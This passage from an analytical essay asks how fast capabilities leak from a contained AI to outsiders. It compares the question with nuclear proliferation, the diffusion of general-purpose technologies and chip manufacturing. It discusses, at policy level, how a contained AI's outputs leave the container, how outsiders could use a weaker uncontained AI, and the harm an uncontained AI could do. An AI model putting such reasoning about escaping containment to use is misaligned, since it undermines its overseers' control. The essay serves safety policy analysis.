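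The interviewees had a motive to stress judgement, because most of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and a ban looks dangerous if skill decays without practice. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had the most reason to defend the programs. A bigger problem is that nearly all of the interviewees had worked on compact, sophisticated weapons, in which a small error could ruin the result. Heavier and simpler bombs tolerate more error. The interviews are therefore good evidence about the American arsenal but much weaker evidence about what a beginner needs.

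### Copying with stolen papers and with experienced people

Later programmes provide more examples of beginners, and several of these programmes had help. The Soviet Union had an exceptional amount of written help. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of excerpts from a history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of mostly American reports in the safes of the department that handled atomic espionage.

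The Soviet designers decided to copy the American bomb. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, he had to explain why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Much of that time went into building an industry to produce plutonium. Khariton also said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. They probably repeated some of them to verify the stolen papers, as a team working for Stalin had good reason to do. The documents did help the Soviets decide what to work on. The Americans had pursued two fissile materials at once, but the Soviets could safely concentrate on plutonium first.

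Britain took five years to build a bomb, even though it had experienced people as well as information. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them compiled a manual from memory in the hope of avoiding "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was especially useful, because spying had given him an outstanding memory of what the laboratory had done. But nobody in the mission had taken part in every job there, so the British had to work out some of the practical methods again. Their first plan, from 1944, was for an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them working on the weapon. Britain also had less money, and other government departments were reluctant to release skilled staff. The bomb it tested in 1952 differed from the one it had set out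 to copy.

Livermore is the closest case to a test of skill alone, because it could use the American stock of fissile material and its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. It opened in September 1952, and few of its people had ever designed a nuclear weapon. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and one left the device's tower standing. Its first successful test came in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. But the laboratory had tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos, so its failures may reflect ambition as much as inexperience.

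As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell, every foreign programme succeeded at its first test, and they accept this as evidence against a strong version of their view. Tacit knowledge evidently did not have to come from people who had worked in an earlier programme. The Soviet, French and Chinese teams recreated enough of it themselves, though this took several years and a large staff.

Two later cases suggest that acquiring the unpublished skill was still difficult late in the twentieth century. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan the complete design of a bomb that China had tested, but Pakistan still needed several years to master part of it. One official reportedly compared the design to a cookbook, which doesn't guarantee a cake on the first try. Iraq searched the open literature thoroughly and bought a lot of specialised equipment from Western companies. By 1991,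 after about fifteen years, it had neither enough fissile material nor a settled design, and a shortage of skilled people had slowed work on both.

### Whether nuclear weapons can be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the people with the skill would die without passing it on. The documents would survive, but anyone who wanted the bomb back would have to reinvent it instead of copying it. In that sense, people could "uninvent" nuclear weapons. In a newspaper article the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they called the usual view that this is impossible "largely wrong".

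They were more careful in the academic version, which gives three reasons not to exaggerate the effect of lost skill. Everyone would still know that a bomb is possible. Nuclear power stations and conventional weapons work would keep some of the relevant skills alive. And a group content with a crude device might avoid much of the work that every well-documented programme had done. They therefore wanted uninvention to include control over fissile material and political changes that made governments stop wanting the bomb. Lost skill would slow a country down, ideally long enough for inspectors to notice.

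Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly argues that a country can make disarmament harder to reverse by "unmaking" its whole weapons complex. This includes the erosion of tacit knowledge as well as the dismantling of materials and institutions. This claim is much weaker than the claim that the knowledge could vanish, and it is easier to believe.

### The Nth Country Experiment

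Livermore had tested nearly the opposite view thirty years before the uninvention article. After France became the fourth country with the bomb in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the next one, which they called the "Nth country". In 1964 the laboratory asked two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, has compiled the fullest account.

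David Dobson and David Pipkorn had just finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The team could read anything in the open literature and ask the laboratory to do calculations and experiments, as long as these relied only on public information. The supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer by their expression.

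They submitted their design in December 1966. It had taken about three person-years, almost half of which went into the final report and other documentation. They could have finished sooner, but they chose the harder of the two basic types of bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem. The committee's evaluators pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results than interesting physics.

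Nobody built the device, so it is hard to say whether it would have worked. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, a senior designer at Livermore, had told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The historian Alex Wellerstein was unconvinced. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), he noted that censors had removed every passage that might settle the question, and that in a surviving fragment the evaluators had called the designers' confidence in their expected yield unwarranted. His hunch was that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most.

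Documents that the National Security Archive has published since then provide some evidence that the design would have worked. Frank states in the laboratory's final report, *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), that the experiment was successful, and a State Department official who had heard a briefing called the design "workable". Frank helped run the experiment and the official heard about it from the people involved, so neither opinion is an independent check. Still, they make it fairly likely that the design would have produced a nuclear explosion of some size.

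The experiment tested only a small part of the task. Dobson and colleagues state that the laboratory deliberately excluded politics, the production of fissile material, engineering and fabrication. An appendix to an earlier report estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. The physicists were also unusually able, and a leading weapons laboratory did their calculations for them. Frank suggested, when asked, that not just any three physicists could have done the same.

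The experiment and the uninvention article contradict each other less than they seem to. By the mid-1960s, three very good physicists could produce a plausible design on paper using library sources. MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is mostly about the later work of building the weapon and knowing whether it will work. The evaluators' complaint about unwarranted confidence in the yield sounds much like the judgement that the designers later described in interviews. The Nth Country physicists also said that one advantage they had over wartime Los Alamos was knowing that a bomb could be built.

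### How missing skill is rebuilt or replaced

The historian Michael Aaron Dennis examined the same cases in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" and not a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer.

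He also pointed out that people build tacit knowledge into machines, so it does not stay tacit. When biologists first used PCR, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. Early cyclotrons, which accelerate particles, usually needed someone from the Berkeley group that had invented them, even though the group had published many papers on how they worked. Companies can now buy particle accelerators for industrial use. MacKenzie and Spinardi agreed that what remains tacit changes over time, and noted that by the 1990s anyone could cheaply buy a computer as fast as the weapons laboratories' machines of the early 1970s. But Iraq had bought many such computers and still lacked people who could use them well.

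Simulation can replace some practice, but it can also hide the loss of skill. In 1958 the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years. Some senior staff left, and those who stayed increasingly trusted their computer programs. After testing resumed, an underground test showed that they had seriously underestimated how much ageing affected their weapons. The programs were as good as before, but nobody had been able to check them against a real explosion for three years.

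Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful nuclear states also gained skill by sending their own scientists abroad, often to civilian laboratories, and then bringing them home. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Carrigan also found that these states almost never recruited foreigners for significant parts of their programmes. Dennis mentions an apparent exception, a former Soviet weapons scientist who seems to have taught Iranian engineers.

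Failing that, people can learn from their mistakes. Iran had plenty of information about centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but many of its own broke and nobody knew why. Engineers eventually found that technicians had been assembling them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced them. Carrigan estimates that Iran lost some centrifuges and probably weeks of work to this mistake. The engineers learned something that no manual had supplied, and the delay was small because they could keep trying.

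### Why only nine states have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There were far fewer. These are the countries with the best-known dates, with the start of each programme as given by MacKenzie and Spinardi:

| Country | Programme began | First test | Wait from 1945 to start | Start to first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | – | 3 years |
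| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | none | 4 years |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 2 years | 5 years |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 10 years | 5 years |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 10 years | 9 years |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 19 years | 10 years |

Pakistan followed with tests in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel, the ninth nuclear state, has never admitted to having the bomb. South Africa built its first weapon in 1979 but later dismantled its arsenal.

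From France onwards, countries waited longer before starting work on a bomb than they spent on the work. This suggests that nuclear weapons spread slowly in large part because governments did not try to build them, though that was not always a free choice. France hesitated partly because of domestic opposition and partly because many people thought only a superpower could build a bomb, a belief that the British test in 1952 undermined. Germany and Japan have had the necessary industry and scientists for decades without building a bomb, and treaties and alliances explain this better than any lack of skill.

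Fissile material probably explains most of what happened once a government had started a weapons programme. Building the reactors that made American plutonium employed 45,000 people at its peak, fifteen times the technical staff of Los Alamos. Plants on that scale are expensive and hard to hide, which gives inspectors something to look for. The National Security Archive still calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier. But the effect of material is hard to separate from that of skill, because producing the material also takes skill, as Iran's broken centrifuges show. Nearly every programme also designed its weapon while producing the material, so the dates don't show how long the design alone would have taken.

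Livermore's two and a half years is the best available figure for that, and it comes from people who were trying something new with the support of the whole American weapons programme. It seems reasonable to say that missing skill delays a determined government by a few years, that missing material can delay it much longer, and that whether it starts depends on politics. The political barrier can weaken even if the other two don't. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that SIPRI's researchers see more governments turning to nuclear weapons for their defence, and that nuclear policy in Finland and Sweden has changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

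### Which parts of the comparison hold for AI

AI also has a physical chokepoint, the advanced chip, and a very large computing cluster is conspicuous in some of the same ways as a plutonium plant. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a given AI requires, just as the amount of uranium required keeps falling in Toner's thought experiment.

Building a frontier AI also takes hands-on engineering, as Pilz and colleagues pointed out, so a new developer should expect to have to work out many of the methods again, as the British did despite knowing the principles well. The developer will probably do this faster, though, because they can run many small training experiments in a week and learn from each failure, whereas nuclear tests are so expensive and politically sensitive that weapons designers could run only a limited number. The delay may therefore be closer to the weeks estimated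 for Iran than to the years taken at Livermore.

A more fundamental difference between software and a bomb is that software costs almost nothing to copy. Fuchs handed over a description of a bomb, and the Soviet Union still had to build an industry to make one. A finished training program already contains the skill its authors put into it, so the recipient needs only computers to run it.

An AI may also supply the skill directly. MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. That was fair for systems whose programmers had to write out the rules, but a system that learns from examples can pick up a skill that nobody has put into words. It can then explain the skill to a beginner or do the work itself, at least if the work is done on a computer. Machining a metal part or running a chip factory still takes equipment and practice.

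Containment limits this to some extent. Outsiders can't show a contained AI their failed experiment and ask what went wrong, so a written answer that leaves the container is more like Fuchs's papers than like a colleague from Los Alamos. But they may have a weaker, uncontained AI that can read the answer, try the method and work through the errors. The Soviet designers had nothing like that. How much skill an outsider is missing will depend more and more on how good the weaker AI is.

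## Steam, electricity and computers: how general-purpose technologies spread

Almost every business can use AI, as it can electricity or computers, whereas very few organisations could use a nuclear weapon. People who forecast how AI will spread therefore often start from the history of electricity and computers.

Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard definition in *General Purpose Technologies: Engines of Growth* (1995). Most of the economy can use such a technology, it keeps improving for a long time, and it makes further invention more worthwhile in the industries that adopt it. The electric motor, for example, made it worthwhile to invent the portable drill, and sales of drills in turn help pay for better motors. But the makers of the technology and the industries that could use it may each wait for the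 other to move first, which is one reason these technologies can take so long to catch on.

### Decades between invention and use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates adoption lags for 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones, cars, electricity and the internet, using data on 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country.

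Historical statistics often begin long after a technology arrived, so they worked out the starting date from the shape of the later growth. In their model, a country that adopts a technology in year $T$ goes on to add newer versions of it every year. The variety of versions raises productivity, quickly at first and then more slowly, and contributes a term

$$c \ln(t - T)$$

to the logarithm of total use in year $t$. They took the constant $c$ from American data. The term grows by about $c/(t-T)$ a year, which is $c/5$ five years after adoption but only $c/50$ after fifty years. If growth is still slowing sharply, once income is allowed for, the country probably started recently. The method ignores how much of the technology a country has, so a country with only a few ships can still count as an early adopter.

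Merchant ships with engines are a good example. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, and the model dates adoption to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The curve fits Japan badly because the Second World War destroyed nearly all of its merchant fleet.

The method also failed in nearly a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, implying that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before it was invented. Comin and Hobijn dropped those cases. In the 836 they trusted, the average lag was 47 years and the median 35. (The published version, Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), gave an average of 45.) The standard deviation was 39 years, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular case. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation, and differences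 between countries only 18%.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, applied a similar method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. These are some of their averages:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
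| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Newer technologies have generally spread faster. Comin and Hobijn estimated that the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country is 4.3 years shorter for each decade later the technology was invented. Part of this trend arises because their data stopped in 2003, so no country could show a lag of more than 20 years for the internet, and countries that had not yet adopted it were left out of the estimate. But the trend was almost as steep for technologies invented before 1950, which the cut-off affected much less, so most of it is probably real. Solar power, though recent, spread slowly.

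The arrival of a technology also differs from heavy use of it, and Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) built this distinction into the model. Using this measure, Fink and colleagues found that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. The figure for 4G was 135%, but the 4G data count everyone within reach of a signal, including people without a phone.

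### Why factories were slow to benefit from electricity

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation of these delays in a short 1990 paper comparing the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had joked that people could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David replied that electricity had been just as disappointing at the same stage.

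*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes factories before electrification. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. The shafts and belts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required.

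Factories began using electric motors in 1883, but at first they put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could draw power from a dam some distance away, but the work on the factory floor stayed much the same. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Managers could get rid of the shafts and arrange the machines to suit the work only when factories adopted "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor.

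A new factory layout could require a new building, and the old buildings still worked. In a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, David blamed the delay in electrification on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" designed for steam and water power. According to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000), electric motors accounted for less than 0.5% of the mechanical horsepower in American manufacturing at the end of the 1880s, about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. Their share passed half only around 1920. Devine put it at 78% by 1929, and found that output per hour of work in manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards.

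David notes that this timing is partly a matter of algebra. Suppose a new method saves a fraction $k$ of the cost of production, and a share $s$ of factories use it. The average cost is then $1 - ks$, and productivity grows at the rate

$$\frac{k\,\dot{s}}{1 - ks},$$

where $\dot{s}$ is the speed at which factories switch. If adoption follows the usual symmetrical S-shaped curve, they switch fastest when half of them have already done so. The denominator is still shrinking at that point, so productivity growth peaks slightly later. A technology that is bound to succeed can therefore have little visible effect for decades.

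Steam had been even slower. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's invention.

Computers took less time. The first program stored in a computer's own memory ran in Manchester in 1948, and American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s. By David's figures, computers provided only 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, but 18.4% by 1992. Between 1979 and 1997 that share grew by about 26% a year, almost exactly as fast as the share of factory power from motors that drove machines had grown between 1899 and 1914. David warned that the match may well be a coincidence, and that nobody can predict the future path of computers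 from the history of the dynamo. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found differences between the two eras. For example, Americans adopted electricity more broadly, and the productivity slowdown was worse in the computer era.

### Using a technology, copying it and advancing it

All of these figures measure use. "Diffusion" can also mean copying, where someone new makes a working version of the technology, or advancing, where someone makes a better version than anyone had before. A bakery that buys an electric mixer uses electricity without learning how to build a motor.

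Electrical companies copied each other long before most factories used what they sold. New York and London both had generating stations at the start of the 1880s, according to an article on the History News Network. In 1893, about a decade after Edison first sold electric power, the American company Westinghouse and the German company Siemens-Halske both proposed electrical systems for the same textile mill in South Carolina. Electric motors then provided less than 5% of the horsepower in American factories. It took almost four decades from Edison's first sales for American factories to get half their power from electricity, and the average country adopted electricity after 49 years.

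The gap was even wider for computers. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton circulated design reports for a computer it was building, and by 1956 teams had built closely related machines in Stockholm, Sydney and Rehovot in Israel. Israel was poor and only seven years old when its machine started working in 1955, but it had help from Gerald Estrin, an engineer who had worked on the Princeton computer and brought some of the tacit knowledge with him. Small countries were therefore copying computers within eight years of the first stored program, and 24 years before computers provided even 1% of equipment services in the United States.

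Advances in the technology remained much more concentrated. Most of the countries that built a computer in the 1950s never became leading manufacturers. Comin and Hobijn note that the United States and Britain produced most of the major inventions of the last two centuries.

Countries can also use a technology before they can build it. They adopted 4G within two years on average, but most of them bought the network equipment from a few foreign companies. How quickly countries adopt a technology therefore doesn't show how many of them can build it.

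The causes of slow adoption mostly affect a technology's users. A mill owner had to write off a good building and retrain the staff, and thousands of owners had to do this before the national figures changed. Building a technology, however, takes one capable team with enough money and parts. Averages do not show such a team, just as Mansfield's industry-wide figures did not show the fastest firm. If one country learns to build something in five years and 99 others take 50, the average is still more than 49 years.

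The outputs of a contained AI that matter most for the barrier also have few potential users. A better training algorithm is useful mainly to AI developers, who already have computers and trained staff. They train each new model from scratch, so they can try the algorithm on their next run without rebuilding anything. Chips are more like the old mills, because a company that bought a large cluster last year will probably keep using it even if better chips go on sale. For algorithms, a better starting point than 49 years is the year or so that Mansfield's firms took to learn how a competitor's technology worked.

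Slow adoption does hold builders back to some extent. Customers pay for the development of a technology's next generation, and a country where few people use the technology will have fewer engineers who understand it. In an earlier paper, Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted technologies faster if they had a more educated population, were more open to trade and had already adopted the technology's predecessors. A country that missed several generations of computers would probably struggle both to use an AI and to build one. This is a reason to expect fewer builders, but it gives little indication of how long the best-prepared ones would take.

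### National advantage, institutions and AI use in 2026

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain a lasting economic advantage more by using a general-purpose technology across their whole economy than by inventing it first. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead because it spread machine tools and standardised production through many industries. Japan later led in important parts of the electronics industry but did not overtake the United States, which made wider use of computers. Ding attributes much of the difference to education, particularly whether a country trains many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

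In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of products and from their adoption. Methods can improve quickly, but to adopt a product, a hospital or bank has to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its regulators. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They also caution against measuring adoption by the number of users. Surveys in 2024 found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but their use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

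Microsoft publishes the most regular international figures on AI use. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimated that the share of the world's working-age population using AI rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gave the second-quarter figure as 18.8%. The share was 28.8% in the richer countries of the "global North" and 16.2% in the South, and the gap was widening. More than 70% of working-age people used AI in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore and 33.0% in the United States, which ranked 21st.

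These numbers are rough. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), they cover only selected websites and apps, leave out AI features inside other software, and are less certain for parts of China. The uncertainty about China matters because some of the American developers' closest rivals are based there.

Even so, the figures suggest that a country can lead in inventing AI without leading in its use. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* describes the United States as the world leader in AI innovation, despite its middling rank for use. If Ding is right, the United States has more reason to worry about this than the United Arab Emirates does. But his theory is about reorganising industries, which involves much more than opening a chatbot. The figures are also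 far too recent to test a claim about which countries prosper over several decades.

Ding's argument is awkward for containment. A government that accepted it would want businesses throughout the country to use a contained AI's results, since keeping them secret would lose most of the advantage. More outputs would then leave the container, and more people could pass them on. His theory doesn't predict which of those outputs would help a foreign developer build an AI, or how soon.

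The evidence on Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is mixed so far. Nearly a fifth of the world's working-age population was using AI less than four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while electric motors supplied less than 0.5% of factory horsepower several years after their introduction. But trying a chatbot costs almost nothing, whereas rewiring a factory is expensive. If the share of people using AI kept rising by one percentage point a quarter, it would take nearly eight more years to reach half of the working-age population, although adoption often speeds up before the midpoint. That would be fast by historical standards but would still give institutions considerable time to adjust.

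Even if AI is adopted slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor do not think the ability to build it will spread slowly. In the same essay, they argue against restricting AI to a few trusted developers, partly because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. DeepSeek quickly matched o1 when most of the world's workers had never used such a system. Slow institutions might still limit the harm from an uncontained AI if it needed their cooperation to gain access to money, laboratories or power grids, but they would do much less to stop someone from building it.

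## Chip design and chip manufacturing

Building an uncontained AI requires chips, and a contained AI might design better ones. A new chip can leave the container as a design file or as a finished product, and outsiders need very different things to benefit from each.

### From a file to a working processor

Engineers first design the chip's architecture, deciding how many arithmetic units it will have, how much memory to put beside them and how data will move between the two. They then describe the logic in a specialised programming language and simulate it to find errors. All of this is recorded in files that a competent team could read, but the files often leave out the reasons for the choices, such as which alternatives failed.

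The next step is layout, in which software places every component and wire and produces a file of shapes for each layer of the chip. Three American companies control about 85% of the market for this software, according to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026). The layout file is complete, but it follows the rules of one factory's manufacturing process. Someone who stole a layout meant for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, could not simply send it to a different factory. They could keep most of the architecture and logic but would have to redo the layout.

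The manufacturer turns the layout into masks, plates that carry the pattern of each layer. A lithography machine uses light to transfer the pattern from the mask to a silicon wafer, and other machines etch the wafer and add material. After dozens of layers, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into chips and packages each AI chip with stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Finally, programmers write the software that lets AI developers use the chip efficiently.

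| Step | What people can copy | What takes practice | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and logic | Code, diagrams, tests | Judging which trade-offs will suit future AI models | Very little |
| Layout | The file of shapes | Fitting a design to one factory's process | Design software |
| Masks | Pattern data | Correcting for distortions in the light | Mask-making machines |
| Fabrication | Recipes and machine settings | Finding out why chips fail | Lithography machines |
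| Packaging | Drawings and specifications | Joining the parts without damaging them | HBM |
| Software | The program itself | Making it fast on real workloads | Very little |

Most of the scarce equipment is used in manufacturing, after the design is finished. Software is also an obstacle, even though it is easy to copy. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* describes Nvidia's software as much more mature than the Chinese alternatives, which is one reason Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips for training.

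### How Bell Labs gave away the transistor

The chip industry began with an unusually generous release of knowledge. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, invented the transistor in December 1947 and announced it six months later. The announcement and later papers explained the physics, but other companies still didn't know how to manufacture transistors reliably.

In April 1952 Bell Labs invited its licensees to a symposium that lasted just over a week. About 40 companies came, roughly a third of them from abroad, and each had paid $25,000 as an advance on royalties. They heard lectures on how to make transistors and toured the factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania, where Bell's manufacturing arm produced them. Bell also gave them printed copies of the lectures, which engineers nicknamed "Mother Bell's Cookbook".

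Texas Instruments, then a small company, was one of the licensees. It also hired Gordon Teal, who had grown the crystals for Bell's transistors, and in 1954 it announced the first commercial silicon transistor. The Japanese company that later became Sony took a licence soon after the symposium and sent an engineer, Kazuo Iwama, to visit American factories. He mailed home detailed reports, and the company was selling a transistor radio by 1955. So capable firms took two or three years to go from instruction to a product, even with a willing teacher. Both companies also added first-hand experience to the written material.

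In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by signing a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement that required it to license all its existing patents without royalties, including those unrelated to telephones. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared how often later patents cited these patents and closely matched ones from other companies. The decree increased follow-on invention by 17%, mainly among young and small companies.

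The lasting increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell still dominated that industry and bought most of its equipment from its own factories, so a newcomer with a better telephone exchange had few possible customers.

Anyone could already read Bell's patents before 1956, so the 17% measures the effect of free permission to use them, not the spread of Bell's factory skill. For a contained AI, the result matters mainly because it shows who benefits when an operator licenses the AI's outputs freely. Small companies gain access they didn't have, whereas large rivals can often afford a licence or trade patents for one. An operator worried about the number of AI developers, not just its closest competitor, would have to consider this.

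### What memory-chip makers learned from each other

Making chips involves so much trial and error that a factory may throw away 90% of its early output but less than 10% later on. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), Irwin and Klenow tried to measure how much of this learning reached other companies, using quarterly shipments from 32 firms that sold seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992.

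They assumed that a firm's costs depend on its accumulated experience, $E_i$, and that other firms' output also adds to that experience:

$$E_i = Q_i + \alpha(Q_c - Q_i) + \gamma(Q_w - Q_c)$$

Here $Q_i$ is the firm's cumulative output, $Q_c$ is its country's and $Q_w$ is the world's. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are zero, firms learn only from their own work. If both are one, a firm learns as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own.

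On average, costs fell by about 20% each time experience doubled. The estimates of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ averaged 0.28 and 0.32, so a firm learned roughly three times as much from each chip it made as from each chip another firm made. National borders made no clear difference to this learning, and an American firm learned about as much from a Japanese rival as from another American one.

The spillover was still large in total, because the rest of the world usually produced more than three times as much as any one firm. Suppose a company has made 100 million chips and its rivals have made 300 million. With a spillover of 0.3, the company has the equivalent experience of making 190 million chips. A newcomer that has made none starts with the equivalent of 120 million, and its costs would be only about 16% higher than the company's if the two were otherwise equal.

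That calculation is much too optimistic for a real outsider. Every firm in the data was already selling chips, so it had a factory, trained staff and suppliers. The method also gave each firm its own starting cost, which absorbed the research it had done before production began. Irwin and Klenow had no direct cost figures, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares using a standard model of competition. They also could not tell how the learning spread, so firms may have paid for some of the knowledge or traded for it, as the steelmakers von Hippel interviewed did.

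They found that experience with one generation of memory chips helped substantially with the next in only two of seven cases. If that is typical, a follower can wait for a new generation and start almost level with the leaders. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied a different kind of memory chip and also found that firms learned mostly from their own production and that a rival's nationality mattered little. But in his study, learning consistently carried over between generations, which would favour established producers.

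Goldberg and her colleagues tested this on newer data, from 2004 to 2019. They estimated a learning rate of about 22% and found large spillovers between countries. They think the spillovers arise when a chip designer works with manufacturers in several countries, when engineers move abroad, or when companies license technology. They call the spillovers "neither automatic nor inevitable" because companies can refuse to do any of this.

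The history they collected supports that. They found no country other than the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. South Korea's three large chipmakers had 22 technology alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985, and Taiwan's government set up a pilot plant with the American company RCA. China subsidised its industry for decades, but for much of that time foreign firms had little reason to share their best technology with it. A spillover coefficient estimated among trading partners therefore doesn't apply to a country that the leaders are trying to exclude.

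### Chips laid out by AI

AI has contributed to chip design for several years. The best-known case is AlphaChip, a system that Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues at Google described in *Nature* in 2021. In an early part of the layout, it places the large blocks of a chip one at a time on a grid. A program then scores the result by estimating how long and how crowded the wires will be. Over many attempts, AlphaChip learns which placements lead to good scores. It can also train on older chips before starting on a new one.

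The Google team reported that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce plans at least as good as those that took engineers months. Google used AlphaChip for its own AI chips, called TPUs.

Other researchers doubted the comparison. Satrajit Chatterjee, who had led a critical study inside Google, lost his job there in 2022. In 2023, a group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that older techniques and commercial software often did better. The Google team replied that the group had skipped the training on older chips and used far less computing power. *Nature* investigated the complaints and published an addendum to the paper in September 2024, which did not satisfy the critics.

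The dispute has been hard to settle because Google has never published the TPU layouts behind its main claim, though it released the method, then the code, and eventually a trained version of the system. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is reasonable evidence that it helps. Google says AlphaChip placed 25 blocks of the sixth-generation TPU and shortened their wiring by about 6% compared with the engineers' plans. That is a worthwhile saving, but nobody could build a competitive AI chip with AlphaChip alone.

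If Google is right, a group of leading experts had the paper and much of the code and still could not get the method to work properly, as one would expect if some of the knowledge was tacit. If the critics are right, there was much less worth leaking than the paper suggested.

AI has also helped design more recent AI chips. Google said it had used AlphaChip for Ironwood, the TPU it introduced in 2025. AlphaEvolve, another Google system, suggested a small change to a TPU circuit. In October 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company's models had found ways to shrink parts of an AI chip that it was designing with Broadcom and planned to start installing in late 2026. He added that the engineers would eventually have found the same improvements, some perhaps a month later.

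In all these cases, AI improved parts of a chip that people had planned. A more advanced contained AI might design a whole chip that no human team would have designed for years. The chip's design file would be worth much more to a thief, but the thief would still need somebody to manufacture the chip.

### Who could use a leaked design

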